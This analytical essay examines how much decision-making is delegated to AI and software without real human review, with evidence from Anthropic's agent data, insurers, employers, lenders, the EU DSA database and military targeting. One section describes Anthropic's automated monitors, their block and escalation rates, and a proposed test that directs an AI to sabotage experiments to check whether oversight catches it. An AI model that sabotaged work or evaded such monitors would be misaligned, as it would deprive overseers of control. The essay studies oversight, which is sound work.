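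Experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The sample covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study was averaging about five a day. Anthropic points out that such users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that the program's default settings pushed newcomers towards approval. Those defaults have since changed for individual and team plans, so the same curve measured today would look different even if people's habits hadn't changed. The company also notes that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can run it to see whether it works; legal advice drafted by an agent can't be tested this way.

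There is also a limit to how many agents one person can monitor. The median turn took about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. If an agent works for 45 minutes and its result takes five minutes to check, one person who does nothing but check results can keep up with ten agents. Claude eases the load somewhat by stopping to ask questions, which it did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but this is a form of exception review in which the agent decides what the person reviews.

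Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' systems had made through its programming interface. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. This drop is the most worrying result, since complex tasks are where a person might add most. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who grant more freedom.

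The 0.8% comes to about 8,000 calls. The headline figures don't show how many of those calls involved a person, and weighting by stakes would require that breakdown. Reversibility is also a poor measure of importance. An agency may reverse a wrongly refused benefit only after the claimant has lost her home, whereas most emails to customers are harmless even though they can't be unsent.

Claude assigned all these labels because privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from reading the data. When the researchers checked the labels by hand, those indicating no human involvement were nearly always right, but some indicated involvement where there was none. So 73% probably overstates the human involvement visible in the transcripts. However, customers may check the results later, where Anthropic cannot see it. The sample also covers only one company's models, gives extra weight to long jobs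 with many steps, and draws nearly half its calls from software engineering. Being involved "in some way" also requires much less than meaningful review.

### Thirty thousand agents

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on its own research. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, about 30,000 agents were working at any given time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens. That month it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked some 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second monitor reviews the agents' transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week, of which about 50 go to people.

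Giving each of the billion decisions a ten-second glance would occupy about 22,000 people for the month. Reviewing them all would make little sense, since a "decision" here may be as small as opening a file, but 50 escalations a week is still very few. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives the second monitor's flagging rate as one or two transcripts per thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People therefore see one in every one to two million through this route. Two people could review 50 cases a week even at an hour each, so the number is presumably limited by Anthropic's escalation threshold. Anthropic could send people several times as many transcripts, including some that no monitor had flagged.

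The researchers who set the agents' tasks are also supposed to approve the results. A block rate of one in 47,000 is as ambiguous as a low override rate, because the agents may rarely misbehave or the monitor may rarely catch them. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues (2026) that would help distinguish these explanations. As a planted-error test of the monitor, a company would direct an AI system to sabotage experiments and check whether its oversight caught the sabotage.

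The same post introduced the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which aims to measure how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. In August, 26% of the work was at AL4, up from under 1% in February, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above. At AL5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy the solution alone. Anthropic put none of its measured work at that level.

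The index comes closer than any other published figure to the share that Kulveit and colleagues wanted companies to report, but 26% is not Anthropic's delegated share, because the scale measures how much of the work the AI did, not how well people reviewed it. By definition, a person approves the output of AL4 work, but Bodkin and colleagues object that the person can do so without understanding it. If people check AL4 work properly, none of it counts as delegated. If they approve both AL4 and AL3 work without checking it, the delegated share could be far above 26%. The index also counts research tasks, most of which aren't consequential decisions, although a change to how the company trains its next model could be a very consequential one.

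Anthropic did the rating itself, using its own models to assign levels based on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today reports that the company acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk in having AI evaluate AI-generated work. Slack messages may leave out small corrections that researchers made, which would overstate the AI's part, or routine work that nobody discussed because an agent had done it, which would understate it. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large for the rating method alone to explain, but a later move from 26% to 30% would be hard to interpret unless the company kept its method fixed.

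Outsiders have begun to check some of Anthropic's claims. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. It found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, and METR measured speed, so the review does not show how much of the extra work anyone checked. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) reports that the company also plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its employees. These evaluators could take a random sample of agents' finished work, ask the researchers who approved it to explain it, and report how many could.

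## How do insurers, employers and lenders review automated decisions?

Insurers, employers and lenders keep records, but the people they refuse rarely see them. Most public evidence about these industries comes from leaked documents, lawsuits, regulators' inquiries and companies' voluntary reports about themselves. AI developers, by comparison, log almost everything their agents do, and some publish the totals.

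### Refusing a medical bill

Cigna, an American health insurer, covers or administers plans for 18 million people. In 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum described how the company handled some of its cheaper claims. When a doctor's office bills Cigna for a test, software checks a list, which the company calls PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis), of the tests it accepts for each diagnosis. If the test isn't listed for the patient's diagnosis, the software marks the claim for refusal and sends it to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims. The director signs refusals in batches. Former employees said the directors saw no patient records.

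Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims through its PxDx system over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. ProPublica took the average from internal documents and did not explain how Cigna had timed the work. It also saw monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases each director had cleared. One former Cigna doctor remembered refusing 50 claims in 10 seconds, or 0.2 seconds each. Nobody can open and read a medical file in either time. The 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours if each had taken five minutes.

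Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but it declined to answer further questions. It also said that its reviews happen after treatment and so do not deny anyone care. That is true, though the patient may still owe the bill.

Cigna's point about payments exposes a gap in the evidence, because ProPublica could not establish how many claims the system approved. If the former employees are right, nearly all of the 300,000 refusals were delegated, but nobody outside Cigna can say what share of the claims the system processed were refusals.

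PxDx also shows that the share of decisions delegated can stay the same while the effects on people change greatly. In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for a test of the autonomic nervous system without looking at the patient's file. Officials considered adding the test to the PxDx list, and estimated that Cigna would then refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying and save about $2.4 million annually. They added the test after a presentation that acknowledged the change would "create a negative customer experience". Doctors did not read the files before or after the change, so human review stayed at zero while thousands of patients began receiving bills. A measure that counts only individual claims would miss the decision to add the test, which was the only decision here that people considered.

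### What lawsuits can add

Two Cigna members later filed a class action in California. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, they also cite the 1.2-second average in their complaint and allege that Cigna's doctors can "instantly reject claims on medical grounds without ever opening patient files". ProPublica had used almost the same words, so the complaint probably isn't independent confirmation. A lawsuit becomes more informative if a judge orders the company to hand over its logs and staff have to testify under oath.

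Families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, another large insurer, in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They alleged that the company used nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need nursing care after leaving hospital, to stop paying for care that patients' doctors considered necessary. They also alleged that more than 90% of the resulting denials were wrong, based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. UnitedHealth replied that the software is a guide and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several of the claims but let those for breach of contract proceed. The judge did not assess the 90% figure, which may not hold for denials that patients did not appeal.

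### Four million denials

The most complete American figures on appeals cover Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of government-run Medicare. Doctors often need the insurer's permission before providing expensive care such as a hospital stay. Insurers must report to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, how many requests they decided, how many they denied, how many patients appealed, and how the appeals turned out.

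KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by a health policy research organisation, found that insurers denied 4.1 million requests that year, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers reversed 80.7% of those in whole or in part. That is about 380,000 reversals, or 9% of all denials. If every denial had been appealed and reversed at the same rate, the share would have been 81%. KFF adds that some requests may have been denied at first because they lacked the right documents.

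Data from the government's own Medicare programme give some support to the idea that people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. In 2022, patients and suppliers appealed only 1.5% of denials for certain medical equipment, and 63.9% of those appeals succeeded. For ambulance transport, they appealed 19.6% of denials and won 26.3% of those appeals. Medicare Advantage fits this pattern less well. Kaiser, which runs its own hospitals, had the lowest appeal rate (1.6%) and the lowest reversal rate (51.0%) of the large insurers.

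Comparing insurers' denial rates can be equally misleading. UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests and Elevance 4.2%, but both denied about 13 requests for every 100 members, because Elevance decided 3.0 requests per member and UnitedHealth 1.0. An insurer that requires permission for more routine care can lower its denial rate without denying care to fewer patients.

CMS does not ask whether software recommended a denial or how long anyone spent on it, so the 4.1 million denials are not a count of delegated decisions. The data also leave out PxDx-style refusals, because KFF's analysis excludes decisions about care that patients have already received (Becker's, *53 million Medicare Advantage prior authorization requests in 2024*, 2026). People seem to contest these refusals less often. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal, and PBS, citing federal data, reported that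 patients appealed about two in every thousand of the 49 million denials that insurers issued in 2021.

Many states already required a doctor to review a claim before the insurer refused it on medical grounds. Arizona's HB 2175, passed in 2025, more explicitly requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement, without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source. Maryland's insurance regulator had told ProPublica that directors who rubber-stamped the software's output would have difficulty complying with its existing rules. The main obstacle was therefore checking compliance, rather than the wording of the law. A regulator needs the review times to know whether a doctor who signed a denial also read the file, and insurers hold those records.

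### The candidates nobody opens

A job candidate answers questions online, software turns the answers into a score for "fit", and a hiring manager sees the scores on a dashboard and chooses who goes on to the next stage. Employers generally told Britain's data protection regulator that this was decision support, because a manager makes the selection.

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, drew on talks with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The regulator compared what employers said their managers did with evidence of how managers worked when they had many applications. It frequently saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates, and employers could not consistently show how they prevented managers from relying too heavily on the scores. It concluded that many employers were probably making solely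 automated decisions without realising it.

In an ICO example, a hiring tool labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but in practice he studies the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though he clicked the button himself. A successful candidate in the same process may have had a careful human review.

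An auditor who looks only at the people an employer hired could easily reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose a manager receives 1,000 applications, reads 150 closely and rejects the other 850 based on their software scores. Everyone he hires will come from the 150, so the auditor would find careful human review in every new employee's file, although software settled 85% of the decisions. She has to sample rejected candidates, whose records an employer has less reason to keep. If the dashboard logs which applicants' answers the manager opened, she can check whether he looked at a rejected candidate's answers without asking him.

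Employers sometimes argue that people are involved because psychologists or recruiters designed the scoring. The ICO did not accept design work alone as meaningful involvement, because it happens before anyone applies and cannot change a particular candidate's result.

The inquiry provides better evidence than a questionnaire because the regulator did not rely only on employers' descriptions of their own systems. But it did not count decisions, and *Recruitment rewired* reports "most" and "many" employers without giving a share. The employers volunteered, and the ICO says its work was neither an audit nor an investigation. Other employers could be worse if the volunteers were unusually confident that they complied, though smaller firms could be better if the volunteers were large employers with unusually long queues of applications.

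If most of these employers sincerely described automated rejections as decision support, surveys that ask organisations to classify their own systems will probably miss a lot of delegation.

### Loans with nobody involved

Upstart, an American company whose software assesses borrowers for lenders, tells investors that more than 90% of its loans are "fully automated, with no human intervention by Upstart". In most successful applications, no Upstart employee is involved before the borrower gets the money. According to Quartr's *Upstart (UPST) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026), 91% of the 425,356 loans in the first quarter of 2026 were fully automated, or about 387,000.

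This is one of the few published figures based on a stated number of individual decisions, but it covers only loans that Upstart's customers received. It excludes applicants whom the software turned down, who are the people most likely to want a human review. Refusals could be more automated than loans if the software rejects people instantly, or less automated if staff examine doubtful cases. The phrase "by Upstart" also leaves unclear what the lenders' employees do.

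Upstart's automation rate varies widely between products. According to AllMind's *UPST Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Upstart fully automated only a little more than a quarter of its home loans. Home loans are usually much larger than personal loans, so an average weighted by loan value would probably be below the company average of 91%. Upstart has reason to publish the highest share it can defend, since automation lets it grow without hiring at the same rate.

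British banks and insurers describe themselves very differently to their regulators. For its survey Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the central bank worked with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the answers of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire:

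| What the firm's AI agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

A firm can appear in several rows. With 105 respondents, 2% is about two firms. No more than 9% of firms used agents, or planned to within a year, for sensitive work such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes.

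The last row does not measure the share of decisions that financial firms delegate. An agent that acts within predefined rules also acts without anyone reviewing each action, so the 46% includes some delegation, though perhaps of trivial tasks. The table covers agents, and a conventional credit model that automatically declines loan applicants might not count as one. The 80% who reported decision support also classified themselves, as the ICO's employers did.

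The previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), also contains a figure of 2%, but it is not comparable with the 2026 figure. The 2024 survey asked 118 firms about their uses of AI and found that 55% of those uses involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. The 2026 figure is the share of firms that have a particular kind of agent. The number of decisions made without people could have risen tenfold between the surveys without changing either figure.

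A count of firms that let AI make decisions gives a small broker the same weight as a national bank. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary of the survey, notes that the ten respondents with the most AI had 43% of all reported systems and 62% of those that firms considered highly important. If one of them let an agent make a million decisions a year, the count would rise by only one firm.

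The respondents were not a random sample. While the survey was open, a law firm's note, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026), encouraged all firms to take part. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector, and that comparisons with 2024 need care because the respondents and questions changed.

Many respondents may also have had little evidence for their answers. Only about half reported ongoing monitoring of their AI, so the others could presumably describe a system's design more easily than how staff used it. In 2024, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because outside suppliers had built it. In 2026, outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms considered highly important, so suppliers may hold some of the relevant records.

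### Polls of managers

Several companies that sell AI products publish surveys with more dramatic results. According to the ICO, the background-checking platform Zinc surveyed 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff, and 37% said they automated rejections entirely. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) describes a survey of 300 banking leaders for the software companies SAS and Microsoft, in which 76% of banks expected to make risk and credit decisions autonomously "at scale" by 2031.

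These polls are weak evidence of how much organisations delegate now. Respondents may interpret "at scale" or "entirely" differently, and a manager who rejects candidates by clicking on a list of red scores may honestly answer that he doesn't automate rejections. Each recruiter's answer counts equally, whether they have ten vacancies or ten thousand. The banking figure is a forecast, so it doesn't show what banks do today.

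The sponsors also have something to sell. SAS makes risk-management software, and its survey found that only 18% of banks had fully working AI governance. SAS benefits from asking about this weakness and publicising it, but bankers have little reason to invent it, so I would not dismiss the result entirely.

Wording alone can greatly change survey results. CIO Dive reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found that 93% of the financial firms using AI agents gave them autonomy. The British survey's 2% referred to *broad* autonomy. Both figures could be accurate if most firms let their agents do a few things unsupervised.

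### Why the figures do not add up

To combine the evidence into one share, an analyst needs the number of delegated decisions and the total number of comparable decisions in each industry. None of the main sources supplies both:

| Evidence | What it covers | Delegated decisions | All comparable decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna's documents (ProPublica) | Refusals over two months in 2022 | More than 300,000, if the former staff are right | Unknown, because approvals are missing |
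| Insurers' returns to CMS (KFF) | Requests for permission in 2024 | Unknown | 52.8 million |
| Inquiry into hiring (ICO) | Practices at more than 30 employers | Unknown | Unknown |
| Upstart's results (Quartr) | Loans made in early 2026 | About 387,000 | Unknown, because refusals are missing |
| Survey of UK finance (DIGIT) | Firms with each kind of agent | Unknown | Unknown |

An average of these percentages would mean little because they are shares of different things (denials, loans and firms) from two countries and several years. Weighting them would not help because most of the weights are missing.

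The sources also err in different directions, by unknown amounts. Journalists and claimants tend to publish the worst practices they find, so Cigna's 1.2 seconds, though strong evidence about Cigna, is poor evidence about the average insurer. The ICO checked employers' descriptions of their practices but relied on volunteers. Upstart has a commercial reason to report a high share of automated decisions, while a bank answering its regulator has a reason to report a low one.

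Regulators could estimate much more accurately how many decisions get no meaningful human review by asking each organisation for the same few counts. For each type of decision, the organisation would report how many cases it approved and refused, how many files in each group a reviewer opened before the decision, and how many refusals people appealed and won. CMS already collects approvals, denials and appeals for Medicare Advantage and is testing more detailed returns this year, so it would mainly need to add the number of files opened. Regulators could then check a few hundred randomly chosen denials to see whether anybody had read the files.

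## What do public registers of automated decisions record?

The European Union already collects records similar to those regulators could ask insurers and employers to file. Since September 2023, online platforms have had to tell the European Commission each time they take down or otherwise restrict something a user has posted, and whether software made the decision. The Commission publishes these records in the Digital Services Act (DSA) Transparency Database, which anyone can download. Governments in the United States, the Netherlands and Britain also publish registers, but these list AI systems instead of individual decisions.

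### From decision to record

When a marketplace takes down a small shop's listing for a lamp, Article 17 of the DSA requires it to send the shop a statement of reasons. The statement must include the restriction, the rule and facts the marketplace relied on, and whether it used automated means. Article 24(5) requires the marketplace to send the Commission a copy without personal data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the statement appears in the database the next day, stays searchable for 180 days and remains in the downloadable daily files for 18 months. The database leaves out the listing itself, so a reader can't judge whether the marketplace was right to remove it.

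The European Commission's *API and Schema* lists the fields that a platform fills in. They include the type of restriction (such as removing a post, stopping payments or closing an account), the legal or contractual ground, the date of the post and the date the decision took effect. Two compulsory fields concern automation. The platform enters yes or no for whether software detected the item, and labels the decision as fully automated, partially automated or not automated. The schema doesn't define these three labels.

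If software flags the lamp and a moderator confirms the removal, the marketplace can reasonably call the decision partially automated, whether the moderator took two seconds or ten minutes. The form has no field for who reviewed the item, how long they took or whether they disagreed with the software. Only the "fully automated" label is direct evidence of delegation, and each platform decides when to use it.

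A platform also files nothing when it leaves a post up. If a woman reports threats against her and software dismisses the report, the database has no record of that decision, although it may matter far more than the one about the lamp.

### Reading the 43%

In early September 2026, the European Commission reported 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, 43% of them fully automated, or about 1.6 billion automated decisions. The total grew from 2.4 billion in the Commission's late June count to 4.7 billion on 16 November, according to *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), a study of decision records by an independent researcher. Each count covers the previous 180 days, so platforms were filing at nearly twice the rate by November. The study doesn't give the automated share for that date, and it may have changed.

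Maynard found in *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions*, a blog post about a personal data project, that Google Shopping files the large majority of statements, nearly all for product listings outside what the marketplace accepts. His estimate of a couple of billion statements a month is about three times the rate implied by the Commission's September total, so his figures are best treated as rough. But a platform that files 60% of all statements can lower the overall automated share by 20 percentage points by relabelling a third of its own as not automated.

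The result also depends on which platforms a researcher includes. *Trading nuance for scale* examined 439 million statements from eight very large platforms and found that the platforms enforced the vast majority of their decisions automatically.

Many of these decisions would not count as consequential. Removing one lamp listing rarely does much harm, but closing the account the shop relies on for its income may ruin it, and the database counts each as one statement. An analyst could separate the two, because the form records account closures and payment restrictions in their own fields.

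### Checking the labels

Platforms must also publish regular reports with totals for their moderation, and since July 2025 these reports have had to use a common template. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the reports for the second half of 2025 with all 630 million statements that eight social media platforms filed in those months.

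| Platform | Statements filed | How it labelled the decisions | What the other evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 169 million | 91% fully automated | Its own report gives a fairly similar picture |
| Facebook and Instagram | 237 million | None fully automated | Their own reports describe extensive automation |
| Pinterest | 169 million | 99% partially automated | Its own report describes very high levels of full automation |
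| X | 0.2 million | Nearly all not automated | Nearly all took effect on the day of the post |

Dates can expose a false label because people take time to notice and judge posts, so human decisions should come after varying delays. X reported same-day action in practically every case, which is harder to believe because it attributed all its statements to notices from outside the company. Someone would have had to see and report each post, and a moderator would have had to reach the report, before the day ended. Trujillo and colleagues call this implausible. Human review would have been feasible at X's volume, since the company filed only about 1,200 statements a day and fewer than 20 people could have given each one five minutes.

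The dates may be wrong instead of the label. Brandes found a statement in which a platform said it didn't know when the content had been posted, so it had entered the date of the decision in order to upload the form. If X did something similar, every decision would appear to take effect on the day of the post, whoever made it. The timing test therefore suggests that something in X's records is false but doesn't establish which field.

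Facebook filed 184 million statements about actions it took on its own initiative under its own rules, and reported 172 million such actions in its summary. For Instagram, the figures were 53 million and 56 million. The two sources therefore seem to cover much the same decisions, but they differ on how many were fully automated. When Trujillo and colleagues counted partially and fully automated decisions together, the difference for Facebook was fairly small, which suggests that the gap comes from different definitions of "fully automated". Meta, which owns both platforms, might count a removal as partially automated if a person had once judged an identical picture and software then removed the copies.

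Reviewer capacity can't settle the question for Meta. Spending ten seconds on each of its 237 million statements would have taken about 900 people working six productive hours a day, and spending five minutes on each would have taken about 26,000. Pinterest's use of "partially automated" is similarly unclear. Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest together filed 64% of the sample, so how the two companies interpret one word could change the fully automated share by up to 64 percentage points.

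Other platforms left out most of their decisions. LinkedIn, Snapchat, X and YouTube reported taking about 75 million actions on their own initiative under their own rules, not counting YouTube's advertisements, but filed only about 1 million matching statements. Trujillo and colleagues caution that the data can't show why the reports and the filed statements differ or which are more accurate. Comparing them also can't detect decisions that a platform omitted from both.

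These problems have lasted beyond the database's first months. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) audited 353 million statements from the first 100 days, and *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) sampled 131 million from November 2023. Both found that platforms reported heavy use of full automation in their summaries but not in their statements. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.58 billion statements from around the 2024 European elections and found that the early concerns about transparency persisted.

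Unlike the statements, the platforms' summaries also include figures on how well their software works. Facebook reported 100% accuracy but a recall of 52%, meaning that the software caught about half of the items it should have. Both figures can be right because nearly all posts are harmless, so software that flagged nothing would still be accurate almost every time. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for advertisements. It probably calculated the two figures differently.

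The 43% is the share of reported restrictions that platforms chose to label as fully automated. It probably understates the share that nobody properly reviewed, because several platforms seem to avoid the label and the partially automated group includes any restriction a moderator approved with little scrutiny. Platforms also have little reason to overuse the label. But the 43% can't serve as a minimum for important decisions, because most of the statements concern product listings.

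### Fifty million reversals

Appeals offer some evidence about the quality of these decisions. The European Commission's press release *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms had reversed almost 50 million decisions since the rules took effect, or 30% of the 165 million that users appealed through the platforms' own complaint systems.

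The Commission did not give the total number of decisions, but the audits give a minimum. The eight social media platforms alone filed 1.58 billion statements between March and October 2024 and 630 million in the second half of 2025. Users therefore appealed at most about 7.5% of decisions over the two years, and platforms reversed at most about 2.2%. As with Medicare Advantage, the 30% reversal rate among appealed decisions may not apply to the decisions that nobody appealed.

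Platforms also reviewed their own decisions. Independent settlement bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they closed, though even fewer users take a dispute that far.

The press release doesn't separate automated decisions from human ones, and the database can't provide that breakdown because it has no field for appeal results. If platforms added one, analysts could compare reversal rates for the two groups, at least on platforms that label their decisions honestly.

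### Registers that list systems

The Dutch, British and American registers have one entry for each system. The British Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard covers people's role in the most detail. A public body explains how the tool fits into a decision, how often staff use it, what they review, what training they need and how people can appeal. The Dutch algorithm register has a text field in which an agency describes how staff check and adjust the results. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's 2024 form for the federal inventory included a question on whether AI that affects rights or safety could take significant decisions or actions without direct human involvement.

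Auditors mainly found that many entries were missing or incomplete. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in December 2023 that most of the 20 agencies with inventories had gaps or errors in them. In October 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in central government and found only about 5% of them in the register. A British parliamentary committee reported in March 2025 that public bodies had published only 33 records by January, although central departments were already required to use the standard. The registers have grown since.

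Even a complete list of systems would not show what share of decisions is delegated to AI. An entry for VioGén, the Spanish police's risk score, could correctly list an officer as the final decision-maker without showing how rarely officers change the score. The entry also wouldn't show whether the system handled 50 cases a year or 100,000. The list would still help an auditor identify which agencies' decision logs are worth requesting. It can also include systems used in policing or benefits, which the DSA database doesn't cover.

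### What a log would have to hold

Brandes held that a stranger who has only the record should be able to explain the decision, see its limits, work through it again and challenge it. From this he derived ten questions that a reader should be able to answer from the record. He found that the DSA form gives enough information to answer four in full, two in part and four not at all. Among other things, the form leaves out why the matter was open to doubt and where to challenge the decision.

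Brandes then read 25 real statements, each from a different platform. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, and one platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the compulsory field for the facts. The sample is small, nearly all of it comes from one day, and a language model did the coding, which he checked. Platforms may not be entirely to blame for vague entries, since *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) suggests that their heavy use of catch-all categories comes partly from poor category design.

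His test is too lenient for measuring review. On the question of who decided, he gives the DSA form full marks because it records the platform's name and whether the decision was automated. To tell a rubber stamp from a review, an auditor needs to know what the person did:

| What the log should hold | What an auditor could find out | In the DSA database? |
|---|---|---|
| Every case from its arrival, including those that software filtered out or left alone | The real number of decisions | Restrictions only |
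| The AI's version and its original recommendation, saved before anyone reviews it | The override rate, and whether an update changed the results | No |
| A code for the reviewer, the documents opened and the times of opening and signing | Which sign-offs were too quick to be reviews, and each person's workload | No |
| Whether the reviewer saw the recommendation before reaching a view | How far the recommendation changes decisions | No |
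| The final decision and its effect on the person | How much was at stake | Partly |
| Marks on planted errors and on cases that colleagues decided again | The catch rate and the software's error rate | No |
| The result of any appeal | Some of the errors that got through | No |

An organisation could fill in most of these fields automatically, and would have to at the volumes in the DSA database, which received an average of about 21 million statements a day in early September. It would not have to publish every field. Platforms already give the user a full statement and publish a reduced version, and a register could publish totals for each type of decision and let auditors inspect the individual entries. Publishing reviewers' times by name would put pressure on moderators and caseworkers, who would soon learn to leave files open to make their reviews look longer.

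A detailed record can still be false. Brandes wrote a false record of a decision, turning the dissent into agreement, and it passed every automatic check he had devised. He also cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues, in which some respondents described coworkers falsifying records. In one case, records were changed in bulk before an audit and changed back afterwards. The reviewer's software should therefore record the times itself, and a copy should go promptly to someone outside the organisation's control. The DSA database gives platforms much more leeway than this. The median delay between decision and filing was 17.6 days at TikTok and 30.9 days at X, although the law requires platforms to file without undue delay.

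An organisation that can't send full records every day could instead send a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. If anyone edits the file, the code no longer matches it. Trujillo and colleagues propose hashes for the platforms' summary reports, and the same method would work for logs. It would reveal later changes, but not entries that were false when the organisation made them. To find those, an auditor would have to compare a random sample with records from elsewhere, such as the software supplier's logs or the reviewers' shift rotas.

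The European Commission discussed the database with the largest platforms and national regulators on 2 December at its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026). An easy improvement would be a compulsory yes-or-no field for whether a person opened the item before the decision took effect. Meta would then have to report this for decisions labelled "partially automated", and an auditor could check the answer against Meta's moderation software.

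## How could delegation be measured in armed forces?

No armed force publishes a record of each decision to attack, whereas online platforms file one when they take down a post. The public evidence comes from insiders' accounts to journalists, a study of American exercises, and officials' replies. An army could still count much the same things as a benefits office, because in both, software makes recommendations and the staff who sign them may have little time.

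### From suggestion to strike

The US military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from a Washington think tank, it combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map, labels possible targets and proposes which forces could strike them. People make decisions at several points before and after such a suggestion:

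| Decision | Who usually makes it | What later reviewers take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Which kinds of target to allow, how much civilian harm to accept, and who may authorise a strike | Political leaders, senior commanders and their lawyers | That the rules are lawful and fit the situation |
| How to classify a place or person in a database | Intelligence analysts, sometimes years earlier | That the classification is still true |
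| How confident the software must be before it suggests a target | Developers and the officers who configure it | That the cut-off is strict enough |
| Whether the suggested target is what the label says | Analysts and imagery specialists | That they looked beyond the software's own output |
| Whether to list the target, with what priority and weapon | Targeting staff and lawyers | That their assessment started from correct facts |
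| Whether to strike | A commander | All of the above |
| Whether to fire or stop | The crew | All of the above |

The third row shows how much someone can decide before the commander sees a file. Suppose, with invented figures, that reviewers have 200 hours in total. With a strict cut-off, the software suggests 1,000 targets, 20 of them wrong, and reviewers have 12 minutes per file. Someone then lowers the cut-off, and the software suggests 10,000 targets, 1,000 of them wrong. Reviewers now have fifty times as many errors to find and 72 seconds per file. An officer who opens one of those files may be unable to tell that the cut-off has changed.

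A wrong classification caused the worst known failure of this kind. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, two American missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation, gives the fullest account, drawing on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon inquiry. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, but satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the two by 2017. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff fed that listing into Maven, and the school was among the recommended targets for the first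 day.

The officials said that some staff at Central Command, which ran the attack, relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag out-of-date intelligence. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon declined to comment while the incident was under investigation. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, reports that Central Command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, has said people keep the final authority over what to attack and when. It adds that nothing published so far shows an AI system choosing the school by itself.

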